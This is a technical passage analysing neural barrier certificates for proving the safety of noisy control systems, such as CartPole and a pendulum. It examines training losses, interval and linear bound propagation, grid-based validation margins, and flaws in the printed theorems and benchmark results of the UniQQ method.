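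In the paper's losses for the unlimited-time upper bound and the linear lower bound over T steps, the transition term sums over S0 only, although the condition covers far more states. This is probably a misprint, since both sums are divided by the number of all grid states. If the sums are taken literally, the loss for the upper bound could reach zero even though no function can meet the printed conditions of that theorem.

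### Pulling the bound towards simulation

The fifth term rewards a tight bound, to keep training away from useless certificates such as the constant B = 1. From each grid state s in S0, UniQQ simulates a number of trajectories and records the fraction f_s that stay safe. L5 is the average over these states of

max(f_s + B(s) − 1, 0) = max(f_s − (1 − B(s)), 0).

L5 measures how far 1 − B(s), the lower bound that B would prove, falls below the observed frequency. In the five-state walk, if the simulated frequency from state 1 is 0.933, the certificate B(i) = i/4 has a shortfall of 0.933 − 0.75 = 0.183, while the exact certificate has essentially none.

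The simulation can also overestimate safety. If 94 percent of the runs from state 1 happen to stay safe, L5 pushes B(1) down towards 0.06, below 1/15, the smallest value possible for a valid certificate. The error is larger when failures come late. Zhi and colleagues define f_s over unlimited time, but a simulation has to stop, so with r = 1.01 and runs of 100 steps, f_s would almost certainly be 1 instead of 0.

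Such errors cannot make a validated result unsound, because the theorem holds for any function B that meets its conditions, regardless of how B was found. If L5 pulls B too low, B violates a condition somewhere and validation rejects it. The search then takes longer or times out. The same is true of sampling errors in L4 and poorly chosen weights.

However, validation does not protect against an error in the theorem itself. The loss for the exponential lower bound over T steps compares f_s with the formula from Theorem 5, and that formula is not always a bound.

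### Polynomials and sums of squares

Before neural certificates, the usual approach was to choose a polynomial of fixed degree for B and compute its coefficients. The conditions then require certain polynomials to be nonnegative. This is hard to check in general, but a sum of squares of polynomials is always nonnegative, and the search for such a sum is a convex optimization problem. Abate classes this as a deductive method, meaning one that constructs a proof directly instead of guessing and checking.

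For example, take r = 1.5, B(s) = s² and the linear bound over T steps with c = 0.1875. The transition condition requires B(s) + c − E[B(next)] to be nonnegative. This expression equals 0.75s², a single square, so the condition holds at every state. Conditions that apply only to part of the state space need a multiplier. To show that B ≥ 1 on Su, where s² − 1 ≥ 0, it is enough to write

B(s) − 1 = q(s) + p(s)(s² − 1)

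with q and p both sums of squares. Here q = 0 and p = 1 will do.

The optimizer returns the certificate and its proof together, up to rounding errors, and needs no grid. The average over δ is also exact, because the expected value of a polynomial depends only on the moments of the noise, such as its mean and variance. But the method requires polynomial dynamics, and a nonnegative polynomial is not always a sum of squares. The optimization problem also grows quickly with the number of state variables. A polynomial of degree 12 has 91 coefficients in two variables and 1,820 in four.

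A neural network controller is generally not a polynomial, but one can approximate it with a polynomial and treat the bounded error as a worst-case disturbance. If the error bound holds for every possible reading s + δ, the resulting certificate also covers noise in the observed state. However, the polynomial may need a high degree. For a function of one variable on the interval from 0 to 1 with Lipschitz constant 1, the standard error bound for Bernstein polynomials is 1/(2√d) at degree d. Guaranteeing an error of 0.01 with this bound takes degree 2,500, although smooth functions often need far less. Zhi and colleagues prefer to represent the certificate as a neural network because a certificate may exist even when none has the chosen polynomial form.

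### Training the controller along with the certificate

If the controller is unsafe, no search for a certificate can succeed, but changing the controller might help. Zhao and colleagues train the controller and the certificate together. Their loss has one term for S0, one for Su and one for the rate of change of B near the level B = 0. The last term depends on both networks, so training can reduce it by changing either one. They then look for violations with an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a formula or proves that there are none.

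One example is a car that drives at constant speed and has to follow a straight line. The state consists of the car's distance from the line and the error in its direction. A controller with 5 hidden neurons and a certificate with 10, trained on a grid of 256 by 256 points without simulation, were enough.

The loss measures only safety, so the trained controller may be safe but useless. In the running example with r = 1.5, a controller that always outputs zero does no steering and leaves the state where it is. The system then never leaves S0, and |s| − 0.75 is a certificate with λ = 0. Zhao and colleagues found that their controllers usually kept the system safe but could perform poorly in other respects, such as stability. They added a loss term for stability and limits on the controller's output. Joint training also changes the controller, so it cannot certify one that has to stay as it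 is.

Other schemes alternate between training a controller by reinforcement learning and computing a certificate for the largest set of starting states they can prove safe. They use each certificate to adjust the reward for the next round, and stop when the proven set contains S0. Zhao and colleagues study deterministic systems whose controller reads the exact state. According to Zhi and colleagues, earlier certificate methods for neural network controllers in general gave no probabilities and left out noise in the observed state.

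### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning often produces a value function V alongside the controller. V(s) is the expected total reward from state s, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t for some discount factor γ below 1. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a suitable reward, V yields a certificate for properties such as "reach b and never enter h" or "return to b again and again".

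In the simpler design, the system earns a reward of 1 at every step spent in a chosen set U, and the certificate is W = 1/(1 − γ) − V, where V is the expected sum of future rewards discounted by γ. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the system reaches U in two steps and then stays there. V is 8.1 at the start, 9 after one step and 10 in U, so W falls from 1.9 to 1 to 0. V rises because each step towards U removes one factor of γ from all future rewards. Choosing U can require knowing which states the system never leaves under the given controller. An alternative design with penalties and a discount that varies with the state avoids this requirement.

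The advantage is that an ordinary learning algorithm replaces a constrained search. But the approach adds little when the property is plain safety, meaning that the system never enters Su. The certificate also needs a set that contains the starting states and that the system never leaves. This set cannot include situations in which the system has already failed, because W would then have to fall by a fixed amount at every later step, which is impossible for a nonnegative function. The set therefore already proves safety without W. Abate and colleagues leave open how to find this set.

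Value functions are more directly useful for the unlimited-time upper bound on safety. The best certificate for the scaled condition is the expected value of γ^κ, which is the value function for a reward of 1 on the first entry into Su and no other reward. Reinforcement learning could therefore supply a candidate certificate.

Abate and colleagues tested their designs on a maze of 400 cells in which a move sometimes slips sideways. For each of eight properties, they took one controller that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that doesn't. The certificate passed its check for all eight controllers that satisfy their property and failed for the other eight. The value functions were exact solutions of a system of linear equations, so the experiment does not show whether a neural approximation would pass. The theory allows random controllers, and a controller that reads s + δ, with fresh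 noise δ at each step, is a random controller of s, so the theory covers this kind of noise in the observed state. However, it can only certify that a property holds with probability 1, and gives no weaker bounds such as 93 percent.

### A loss that is itself a proof

A loss computed from samples can be zero for an invalid certificate, as the example with r = 1.4 showed. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Training with Hard Constraints* by computing the loss from bounds over whole regions. They divide the state space into cells and bound the worst violation in each cell using interval arithmetic, which passes ranges instead of single numbers through the network. If all these bounds are zero, the certificate is valid everywhere and needs no separate validation. Because the guarantee comes from the loss rather than the design of the network, there is no guarantee until training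 brings the loss to zero.

Interval arithmetic can give loose bounds. For |s| = ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) on the cell from −0.5 to 0.5, each ReLU ranges from 0 to 0.5, so interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 1 for the sum, although the true maximum is 0.5. Splitting the cell at 0 gives the exact range on both halves. During training, Kong and colleagues split the cells with the largest violations and merge neighbouring cells that meet the conditions by a wide margin.

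They study continuous-time systems with random disturbances, and prove a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal before entering the unsafe set. Their certificate must decrease on average by a small margin, but only until the system reaches the goal. Its lowest point can therefore lie inside the goal, which avoids the problem with ζ.

For a pendulum with a fixed controller, the method certified a probability of 95 percent in about seven minutes. An earlier method that trains first and verifies afterwards took two minutes but used five times as many cells, and it ran out of memory on a test system with three state variables. The new method handled a system with five state variables in about 32 hours. It can also train the controller together with the certificate, which took about 23 hours for a model of a tilt-rotor aircraft with three state variables.

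For larger systems, Kong and colleagues replace the cells with random samples and optimize only the last layer of the certificate, which turns the problem into a linear program. Without this optimization, the pre-trained networks violated a condition at one or more sampled states in every test. With a million samples, the method handled a system with ten state variables in about a minute and a half. But the guarantee is weaker, because the conditions are shown to hold, with very high confidence, everywhere except on a small fraction of the state space, about 0.013 percent in this case. The certified probability is valid only if the conditions hold there too, and even a small region can matter a great deal if most trajectories pass through it.

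In all these systems, the noise acts on the motion, and the controller receives the true state. To cover noise in the observed state, the loss would also have to bound the average of B over δ, which enters through the controller.

### Why a failed search does not show that the system is unsafe

In the running example, UniQQ's search for a worst-case certificate would time out both for r = 1.4, where the system is certain to fail, and for r = 1, where it is safe but no ReLU network can certify it.

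Even when a suitable certificate exists, the network may be too small to represent it, training may converge to a poor solution, or the bounds used in validation may be too loose to confirm a valid candidate. The violating states that validation returns show only that this particular B breaks a condition there. The system may never visit those states from S0, so they do not prove that it is unsafe.

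Zhi and colleagues therefore label a failed search "Unknown". Two systems got this label although simulations found no failures: the pole on a cart with noise of radius 0.01, and Tora, a cart with a rotating weight, with radius 0.02. Later, 2-inductive certificates proved both systems safe. Showing that a system can fail requires a trajectory that enters Su or a valid upper bound below 1 on the safety probability.

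## Checking a trained certificate at every state

The conditions on S0 and Su concern only the values of B, so validating them means bounding the output of one network over a region. The transition condition also involves the controller, the dynamics and the noise, and validating it takes most of the effort.

### Bounding B on the initial and unsafe sets

Zhi and colleagues check the conditions on S0 and Su by interval bound propagation, the same interval arithmetic that Kong and colleagues use in their training loss. Take the candidate from the 2-inductive example,

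B(s) = ReLU(s + 0.2) + ReLU(−s − 0.2) − 0.75.

On S0, where s runs from −0.5 to 0.5, the first neuron outputs between 0 and 0.7 and the second between 0 and 0.3. Adding the upper limits gives B ≤ 0.7 + 0.3 − 0.75 = 0.25. This bound is too loose to prove B ≤ 0, although the true maximum of B on S0 is −0.05. The first neuron is largest at s = 0.5 and the second at s = −0.5, but interval arithmetic adds the two maxima as if they occurred at the same state.

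Cutting S0 at −0.2, where both neurons switch, gives bounds of −0.45 on the left and −0.05 on the right. Su needs no cut, since the bounds there already show that B is at least 0.45 from 1 to 2 and at least 0.05 from −2 to −1.

The interval bound can therefore fail even when every state in the region satisfies the condition. If a tool returns the whole region as a counterexample, as it might with the bound of 0.25, the certificate is then trained on states that already satisfy the condition. Evaluating B at a few states in the region is a quick way to check whether the violation is real.

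Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. If a ReLU's input x runs from l < 0 to u > 0, its output lies below the straight line

u(x − l)/(u − l).

For the two neurons above, these lines are 0.7(s + 0.5) and 0.3(0.5 − s). Their sum is 0.4s + 0.5, so B(s) ≤ 0.4s − 0.25, which is at most −0.05 on S0. This bound equals the exact maximum of B on S0, and computing it required no cuts.

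Linear bounds are not always exact. A neuron with a negative output weight has to be bounded from below instead, and a line below a ReLU fits badly on at least one side of its kink. Consider the triangular bump

ReLU(s + 0.3) − 2 ReLU(s) + ReLU(s − 0.3),

which has height 0.3. On S0, interval arithmetic bounds it by 1 and the best linear bounds by 0.5. If we cut S0 at 0, the linear bounds on both halves give exactly 0.3. Branch and bound automates these cuts. It computes a bound for a region, discards the region if the bound is good enough, and otherwise cuts it and repeats. If it comes across a state that really violates the condition, it stops and returns that state.

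Exact solvers treat each ReLU as a choice between two linear cases. An SMT solver can search for a state in S0 with B(s) > 0, and mixed-integer programming can do the same using a binary variable for each neuron. Both methods either find such a state or prove that none exists, but if n neurons can switch on or off within the region, they may have to consider up to 2^n combinations.

A solver can also check the worst-case transition condition by searching for a state s and a noise value δ in W with B(f(s, π(s + δ))) > (1 − λ)B(s). In the running example, every function in this inequality is piecewise linear. A pendulum's dynamics contain a sine, so the solver needs nonlinear arithmetic or linear bounds on the sine.

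### Averaging over noise that passes through the controller

For a safety probability, the transition condition contains E[B(next)], an average over δ. If δ can take only a few values, this average is a weighted sum of a few copies of the network, which a solver can handle. If δ is continuous, the average is an integral. For a given s, the controller and the certificate divide W into pieces with a different formula on each, and the pieces shift as s changes. In their survey *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) explain that it is unclear how to compute a closed form for such an integral, and unknown whether one exists in general. They study noise in the system's motion, whereas noise in the observed state also passes through the controller, whose kinks create more pieces.

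The average can still be bounded. Cut W into cells W₁, …, W_m, let p_i be the probability that δ falls in W_i, and let M_i be an upper bound on B(next) for all δ in W_i. Then

E[B(next)] ≤ p₁M₁ + … + p_mM_m.

Interval arithmetic provides each M_i by passing the cell through the controller, the dynamics and the certificate.

In the running example with r = 0.8, let B(s) = |s| and start from s = 0.5. The next state is 0.25 − 0.5δ, and its exact average distance from zero is 0.278. With four equal cells, interval arithmetic gives upper limits of 0.65, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.2, so the bound on the average is 1.55/4 ≈ 0.388. The bound falls to 0.303 with 16 cells and 0.284 with 64. Using four times as many cells cuts the excess over the exact average to roughly a quarter. With two noise coordinates, the same reduction takes 16 times as many cells.

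Linear bounds are more efficient here as well, because the average of a linear function over a cell depends only on the mean of δ in that cell. With the original four cells, they give 0.294. The remaining excess comes from two cells, one where the observed state s + δ crosses the controller's kink at zero and one where the next state crosses the kink in |s|. If the noise acted directly on the motion, the controller's kink would add no error.

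### Volume in place of probability

Zhi and colleagues print a bound that multiplies each M_i by the largest cell volume instead of by p_i. For equal cells, these weights add up to the volume of W instead of 1. With one-dimensional noise of radius 0.01, W has length 0.02, so for the constant function B = 1 the formula gives 0.02 as an upper bound on an average that is exactly 1. For noise of the same radius in two coordinates, as for a pendulum, it gives 0.0004.

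Whether the formula overestimates or underestimates the expected next value of B depends on the unit of length. In the running example with r = 1.4, where the system is certain to fail, W has length 2.8, but in a unit 100 times as large it has length 0.028. Suppose that, in this larger unit, B is 0.1 on S0 and 1 on Su, with straight lines in between. B never exceeds 1, so the formula puts its expected next value at no more than 0.028. Since B is at least 0.1 everywhere, the transition condition appears to hold by a wide margin. With a fine enough grid, the check would certify a safety probability of 90 percent over unlimited time.

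The formula comes from *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, in which Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) prove that a noisy system almost surely settles in a given region. In their tests the noise has two coordinates, with small values more likely than large ones. Each coordinate lies between −1 and 1, so W has area 4, and the printed bound for a constant function is four times too high. Such a bound would be safe but too loose to be useful. Yet on 100 random states of a pendulum, their computed bounds approached the simulated average as they used more cells, so their program presumably used probabilities instead of volumes. Žikelić and colleagues say in their main text that they multiply each interval bound by its probability weight, but their appendix repeats the volume formula.

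Volume is the right weight after the change of variable that Lechner and colleagues use for noise with unbounded support. They replace each coordinate of δ with the probability of drawing a value no larger than it. The new variable is uniform between 0 and 1, so a cell's volume equals its probability. The same step would repair the formula of Zhi and colleagues for bounded noise, provided the cells have equal volume. If they don't, multiplying every term by the largest volume gives the smaller cells too much weight. This is harmless where B is nonnegative but can make the bound too low where B is negative.

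### From grid states to all states

So far the bound on the average applies to a single state. To cover all states, Zhi and colleagues use a rule from Lechner and colleagues. If every state is within distance τ of a grid state, it is enough to show at the grid states that

E[B(next)] ≤ B(s) − ζ, with ζ = τ·L_B·(1 + L_f(1 + L_π)),

where L_B, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the controller. Distances between states are sums of the absolute differences in each coordinate.

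The rule follows from comparing any state s with a grid state g within τ of it, under the same noise δ. The observed states s + δ and g + δ differ by at most τ, so the actions differ by at most L_π·τ. Together, the state and action passed to the dynamics differ by at most (1 + L_π)τ, so the next states differ by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, and the values of B at those next states differ by at most L_B·L_f(1 + L_π)τ. This bound holds for every δ, so it also holds for the average over δ. B(s) may also be lower than B(g) by up to L_B·τ. These two amounts add up to ζ. The noise radius doesn't appear in the formula because the same δ shifts both states.

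The worst-case condition needs slightly less, because it multiplies B(s) by 1 − λ. The margin is then

τ·L_B·((1 − λ) + L_f(1 + L_π)).

For r = 0.8, the running example has the worst-case certificate |s| − 0.9 with λ = 0.5. All three Lipschitz constants equal 1, so for τ = 0.01 the required margin is 0.01 × 2.5 = 0.025. The slack is 0.05 at every state, twice the required margin. A grid with τ = 0.02, which needs about 100 states, would therefore just suffice.

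At each grid state, the check also has to bound B(next) over all of W, but interval arithmetic over all of W at once is too loose. From s = 0, the next state can be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4, but the interval bound on its distance from zero is 0.8. Splitting W at δ = 0 gives the correct bound of 0.4.

For a trained network, a program also has to compute the Lipschitz constants. Žikelić and colleagues multiply one number per layer, the largest sum of absolute weights leaving any one neuron. For both the controller ReLU(−y) − ReLU(y) and the function |s| − 0.9, this product is 2 × 1 = 2, although the true constant is 1. Using 2 for both constants raises the required margin at τ = 0.01 to 0.07, and the check fails. It would pass with τ below about 0.0071. In deep networks the product can be far larger than the true constant, which is why Lechner and colleagues add a penalty for large Lipschitz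 constants to their training loss.

The rule as Zhi and colleagues print it also has a small gap. They test only grid states outside Su, but the only grid state near a state just outside Su may be inside it. With the grid −2, −1.5, …, 2 used earlier, the state 0.9 is close only to 1, which is unsafe, so the check would miss a violation at 0.9. Žikelić and colleagues avoid such gaps by testing every corner of any grid cell that contains a state where the condition must hold.

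### Why the grid test fails over unlimited time

For unlimited-time safety, no grid is fine enough. Let m be the lowest value of B on the state space, and let g be the grid state closest to where B takes this value. Then B(g) ≤ m + L_B·τ, so the test at g requires

E[B(next)] ≤ m + L_B·τ − ζ = m − τ·L_B·L_f(1 + L_π).

The right-hand side is below m unless one of the Lipschitz constants L_B and L_f is zero. (The argument assumes that g is outside Su, as it will be on any reasonably fine grid.)

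For r = 0.8, the valid certificate 10 ReLU(s − 0.9) + 10 ReLU(−s − 0.9) has Lipschitz constant 10, so ζ = 30τ. At s = 0, the test therefore requires 0 ≤ −30τ, which is false for every τ > 0.

The volume formula can hide this problem. For noise of radius 0.01 in one coordinate, it gives one-fiftieth of the true expected value, so the test can pass even where B is lowest. If a candidate with ε below 1 passes the printed test for unlimited time, the computed expected value must have been too low.

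Even without a margin, the condition restricts the shape of a continuous certificate B. Where B takes its lowest value m, the expected next value can be at most m only if the next state almost surely also has the value m. The system therefore almost surely never leaves the set of states where B = m. If ε is below 1, this set lies outside Su, because B is at least 1 on Su and at most ε on S0. Every such certificate is therefore flat on a region from which the system almost surely stays safe forever. A network with a ReLU at its output can be exactly 0 on a whole region, but an ordinary training loss has no term that encourages a flat region that the system cannot leave.

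### Requiring a decrease only outside a target

Žikelić and colleagues avoid the problem as Kong and colleagues do, by requiring B to decrease only outside a target set. They also add a loss term to push the minimum of B into the target. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the system reaches the target without first entering Su. The checks succeeded for three systems, with bounds of 93.3 percent for a system with linear dynamics and limited actions, 92.1 percent for a pendulum and 90.4 percent for an agent steering between two obstacles.

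For plain safety, they suggest leaving the target empty. This works in theory if B no longer has to decrease strictly, but their program still tests for a strict decrease at grid states, so the same contradiction arises. Chatterjee and colleagues describe an empty target with a strict decrease as a stronger requirement than that for an ordinary barrier function, but no continuous function on a compact state space can meet it.

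The theorem also doesn't cover what happens after the system reaches the target. Showing that the system stays safe forever requires a separate proof that it never leaves the target, or at least never enters Su from there. Lechner and colleagues assume that the system cannot leave their target region. In the running example with r = 0.8, the interval from −0.8 to 0.8 has this property, because half of 0.8 plus the largest noise term, 0.4, equals 0.8. A worst-case certificate can provide the separate proof, since it tolerates a margin.

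The strict decrease has a price. Suppose B falls by at least ζ on average in every step until the system reaches the target or Su, and let N be the number of steps this takes. The total expected fall is then at least ζE[N]. At the end, B is at least 1 if the system has failed and at least 0 otherwise, so

B(s0) ≥ P(failure) + ζE[N].

The bound on the safety probability is therefore too low by at least ζE[N]. The five-state walk with state 0 as the target takes 2.2 steps on average from state 1. It needs no margin because it has no states between its grid states, but a margin of 0.01 would lower the best provable safety probability from 93.3 to 91.1 percent. The simple certificate i/4 falls by 1/12 per step on average, which lowers the bound by 2.2/12 ≈ 0.183, from 93.3 to 75 percent.

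The same inequality, ζE[N] ≤ B(s0), also shows that the expected number of steps is at most B(s0)/ζ. Lechner and colleagues use this bound to prove how quickly a system settles. They give the example of a car driving far too fast, where a guarantee that it will eventually slow down isn't enough.

### Paying for the margin over a fixed number of steps

Over T steps, B may rise by up to c per step on average, so the grid test becomes

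E[B(next)] ≤ B(s) + c − ζ.

The condition can now hold at the lowest point of B, as long as c is at least ζ. The safety bound is 1 − B(s0) − cT, so the margin can lower it by as much as ζT.

For the certificate with slope 10 above, B never rises, so c could be 0 if no margin were needed. On a grid with τ = 0.01, the test requires c = 0.3, which makes the bound useless from the fourth step on. For the margin to weaken the bound by at most one percentage point over 100 steps, ζ can be at most 0.0001. This requires τ ≈ 0.0000033, which means about 600,000 grid states for a system with one state variable and 360 billion for a system with two.

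The required margin is proportional to L_B, so it is large for a steep certificate, such as a network that approximates the one built from φ for r = 1.5. The steep part of B determines the margin at every state, including those in the middle of S0, where B hardly changes.

### Bounds that tighten locally

A single Lipschitz constant reflects the steepest slope of B anywhere in the state space. Interval or linear bounds on small cells follow the local shape of B, so they need no margin where B is flat.

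We return to r = 0.8 and the certificate with slope 10, and divide the states outside Su into 40 cells of width 0.05. For a cell from a to b, with a ≥ 0, interval arithmetic shows that the next state is at most b − 0.5a + 0.4 for every s in the cell and every δ in W. For the cell from 0.9 to 0.95 this limit is 0.9, where B is still 0, and it is lower for the cells closer to zero. For the last cell, from 0.95 to 1, the limit is 0.925, so B(next) is at most 0.25, while B(s) is at least 0.5. By symmetry the negative cells pass too. B therefore never rises from any state in these cells, whatever the noise, so 40 interval calculations prove that the system is safe for unlimited time, which the grid test couldn't do with any number of states.

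Even with such bounds, B must be flat on a region that the system never leaves, or there must be a target where the condition does not apply. If a trained network has a single lowest point and the system moves away from it, the candidate violates the condition there, and tighter bounds cannot remove the violation.

Another remedy for steep certificates is to let a network V represent the logarithm of the certificate, so that B = e^V. If L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V, then B changes by at most a factor of e^(L_V·τ) over a distance τ. Repeating the derivation of the grid rule with factors instead of differences gives the test

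E[B(next)] ≤ B(s)·e^(−η), with η = τ·L_V·(1 + L_f(1 + L_π)).

The required decrease is now proportional to B, so it is small where B is small, which makes a large difference when proving high safety probabilities. Proving a safety probability of 99.9999 percent requires B to be at most 0.000001 on S0 and at least 1 on Su. If these sets are 0.5 apart and V rises in a straight line between them, V has slope 27.6, and so does B at the edge of Su. With L_f = L_π = 1, the additive rule requires a decrease of ζ = 82.9τ. A nonnegative B can't fall by more than 0.000001 on S0, so τ has to be below about 0.000000012. The test with factors requires B to fall by only 8 percent on average at τ = 0.001. It still fails at the lowest point of B, where B can't fall any further, so it has to be combined with a target set.

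### Larger networks and more state variables

With a uniform grid, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Lechner and colleagues needed τ = 0.002 for a linear system with two state variables and τ = 0.01 for a pendulum. Given the size of their state space and target, this means at least 52,500 grid states for the linear system and 2,100 for the pendulum. The whole procedure, including training, took 559 seconds for the linear system and 176 seconds for the pendulum. With four state variables, a region of the same shape would need at least 6.1 million grid states at the pendulum's spacing and 3.8 billion at the linear system's.

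Noise in the observed state multiplies this computation, because it usually has as many coordinates as the state. With 100 grid values per state coordinate and 10 cells per noise coordinate, checking a pendulum, which has two state coordinates, takes a million passes through the controller, the dynamics and the certificate, while checking a pole on a cart, which has four, takes a trillion.

Lechner and colleagues suggest using a finer grid only where it is needed. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) does this for continuous-time systems. It divides the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) and refines only those whose bounds are inconclusive. The simplices can be checked in parallel on a graphics processor. The paper studies control barrier functions, which show that at every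 state in a certain set at least one permitted action keeps the system in that set, rather than certifying one fixed controller.

In continuous time the condition concerns the rate of change of B, so the checker has to bound the gradient of the network as well as its value. The gradient is a product of one matrix per layer, and a product of two uncertain numbers is not linear. Vertovec and colleagues use McCormick's relaxation. If x ≥ x₀ and y ≥ y₀, then (x − x₀)(y − y₀) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives

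xy ≥ x₀y + y₀x − x₀y₀,

which is linear in x and y. The upper limits of x and y give another linear bound in the same way, and any weighted average of the two is also valid. For x and y between 0 and 1, the two bounds are 0 and x + y − 1. At x = y = 0.5 both are 0, while the true product is 0.25. The error shrinks as the ranges do, so smaller simplices give tighter bounds.

According to Vertovec and colleagues, SMT solvers and mixed-integer programming scale poorly with network size, and earlier branch-and-bound methods for neural control barrier functions worked only for ReLU networks. Their linear bounds also work for smooth activation functions, and in their experiments they verified larger networks than the leading SMT-based methods could. However, a failed check with these bounds does not show that the candidate is invalid, whereas exact methods can refute a candidate as well as prove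 it. ReLU certificates have no gradient at their kinks, but in continuous time they now have a necessary and sufficient condition that an SMT or optimization solver can check.

None of this transfers directly to the perturbed systems of Zhi and colleagues. Vertovec and colleagues consider systems without noise, and their work on gradients is unnecessary in discrete time, where the condition compares B at two successive states. Linear bounds on the values of B still apply, and Vertovec and colleagues cite earlier work that used them for stochastic barrier functions in discrete time. For noise in the observed state, one would have to propagate the linear bounds from s and δ together through the controller, then through the dynamics and B.

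## What the benchmark experiments and simulations show

In 2024 Zhi and colleagues tested UniQQ on four small control problems. In CartPole, the controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. In Pendulum, it swings a rod up and keeps it upright. In Tora, it steadies a cart on a spring by turning an arm inside the cart. B1 is a nonlinear test system from research on reachability analysis. B1 has two state variables, Pendulum has three (probably because the sine and cosine of the angle count separately), and CartPole and Tora have four. The controllers were trained by reinforcement learning and have two or three hidden layers of 100 or 200 neurons.

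As a baseline for each radius r of the uniform noise, Zhi and colleagues drew 10,000 starting states at random from S0 and simulated 10,000 episodes from each.

### Almost-sure safety in the four systems

The table shows for which noise radii UniQQ found a certificate of almost-sure safety. A dash means that the paper reports no result.

| System | r | Ordinary certificate | 2-inductive certificate | Failures in simulation |
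|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0 | found | – | 0 |
| CartPole | 0.01 | not found | found | 0 |
| CartPole | 0.03 | not found | – | 207 |
| Pendulum | 0 | found | – | 0 |
| Pendulum | 0.01 | not found | – | 675 |
| Pendulum | 0.03 | not found | – | 720 |
| Tora | 0 | found | – | 0 |
| Tora | 0.02 | not found | found | 0 |
| Tora | 0.04 | not found | – | 1,113 |
| B1 | 0 | found | – | 0 |
| B1 | 0.1 | found | – | 0 |
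| B1 | 0.2 | not found | – | 43 |

Eight of these settings have noise. UniQQ certified one with an ordinary certificate and two more with a 2-inductive one. The other five failed in simulation, and an almost surely safe system has probability zero of failing. If the certificates and simulation results are correct, three of the eight settings are almost surely safe and five are not. The comparison could also have exposed a faulty program, since a certificate for any of those five settings would have been wrong.

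The failure counts are harder to interpret because it is unclear how many episodes they cover. CartPole's 207 failures mean a failure rate of about two in a million if they occurred among all 100 million episodes, but 2 percent if the count covers only one episode per starting state. For Pendulum, tripling the noise raised the count only from 675 to 720, a difference that chance could easily produce.

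### The statistical limit behind zero failures

As in the running example, 10,000 episodes without a failure from a single starting state show only that the failure rate from that state is below about three in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence.

The 100 million episodes share only 10,000 starting states. If each episode had its own random start, this limit would fall to three in 100 million, but repeating the same starts does not lower it that far. Suppose the system always fails from a region that makes up 0.03 percent of S0. The chance that none of the 10,000 starting states lies in this region is 0.9997^10,000, or about 5 percent. The simulations alone are therefore consistent with a failure rate of about three in 10,000 for a randomly chosen start. Running more episodes from the same starting states would not change this, whereas a valid certificate also covers the missed region.

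Simulated episodes also have to end, so the simulated frequency of safe episodes tends to overestimate the probability of staying safe forever. Apart from sampling error, an upper bound above this frequency is also above the true probability, but a lower bound below it may still be too high. In the running example with r = 1.01, a false lower bound of 99 percent would look correct.

### Bounds averaged over starting states

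Zhi and colleagues plot the probabilities as curves without printing the values. Each point is the mean of the bounds for the 10,000 starting states, but their definition of probabilistic safety requires a bound that holds for every state in S0. If a certificate gives a lower bound of 0.99 for 90% of the starting states and 0.5 for the rest, the mean is 0.941, but the guarantee for the whole initial set is only 0.5.

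If all the individual bounds are valid, their mean bounds the average safety probability of the sampled states, and approximately that of a random initial state. Zhi and colleagues argue that the bounds hold "on the system level" because each one is certified, but this is true only on average. A uniform bound would have been easy to report. For the unlimited-time lower bound, validation includes a check that B ≤ ε on S0, so the safety probability is at least 1 − ε from every initial state.

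### Why the simulations did not expose the errors

In all the plots, the certified bounds enclose the simulation results. This is weaker evidence that the bounds are valid than it seems, because the training loss penalizes bounds that are far from the simulated frequencies. The bounds can therefore match the simulations even if the formula that computes them from the network's output is wrong.

A false formula can also agree with simulation for a while. In the running example with r = 1.5, the printed exponential lower bound first exceeds the true probability at step 15. A plot that stopped at step 14 would show the bound holding throughout and very tight at the end.

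The next table sorts the UniQQ results by the theorem they rest on and lists what one would need to interpret them.

| Reported result | Printed theorem | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure safety, ordinary certificate | sound | a correct implementation |
| Almost-sure safety, k = 2 | sound | the code, because no certificate can pass the printed check |
| Unlimited time, lower bounds | sound | the code, because the printed grid test rejects every useful certificate |
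| Unlimited time, upper bound | conditions that no function can meet | the code, to see whether it drops the condition on Su |
| Unlimited time, upper bound, k = 2 | false | the same, and 1 − B(s0) as the bound |
| T steps, linear lower bound | sound | a correct implementation |
| T steps, exponential lower bound | true if β ≥ 1 − 1/α | the values of α and β |
| T steps, linear upper bound | false | the repaired formula and the values of β and c |
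| T steps, exponential upper bound | true if T > B(s0)/ε | the values of ε and B(s0) |

All the probability bounds also depend on whether the program weights noise cells by probability; the printed version weights them by volume. The printed grid tests for the two exponential bounds omit the margin ζ, which the proofs of those bounds require.

Two of the three positive results under noise in the first table depend on the check for 2-inductive certificates. As printed, this check tests only one step and requires B to fall by ζ at every grid state, whatever the noise. This is again impossible at the lowest point of B. The networks for CartPole and Tora may well be valid 2-inductive certificates, but the program must have checked them in some other way.

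CartPole has another problem. The grid test requires a Lipschitz constant, but CartPole's controller has none because its output jumps between two forces, +1 and −1. For a certificate based on averages, one could still derive a valid margin by using the noise. If s moves by a distance τ, the probability that the controller chooses a given force changes by at most τ/(2r), so the expected next value of B varies continuously with s. This doesn't help a worst-case certificate, for which the checker has to test both forces near the switch between them.

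This leaves B1 with r = 0.1 as the best supported result under noise, because its theorem is sound, its controller is continuous, and its transition condition contains no average. Among the probabilities, the linear lower bounds over T steps are the best supported.

### Synthesis times and the gain from simulation

The following times, in seconds, include both training and validation.

| Certificate | CartPole | Pendulum | Tora | B1 |
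|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure safety | 1,755 | 1,434 | 623 | 1,022 |
| Almost-sure safety, k = 2 | 1,059 | 812 | 416 | 567 |
| Unlimited time, lower | 2,319 | 1,942 | 280 | 587 |
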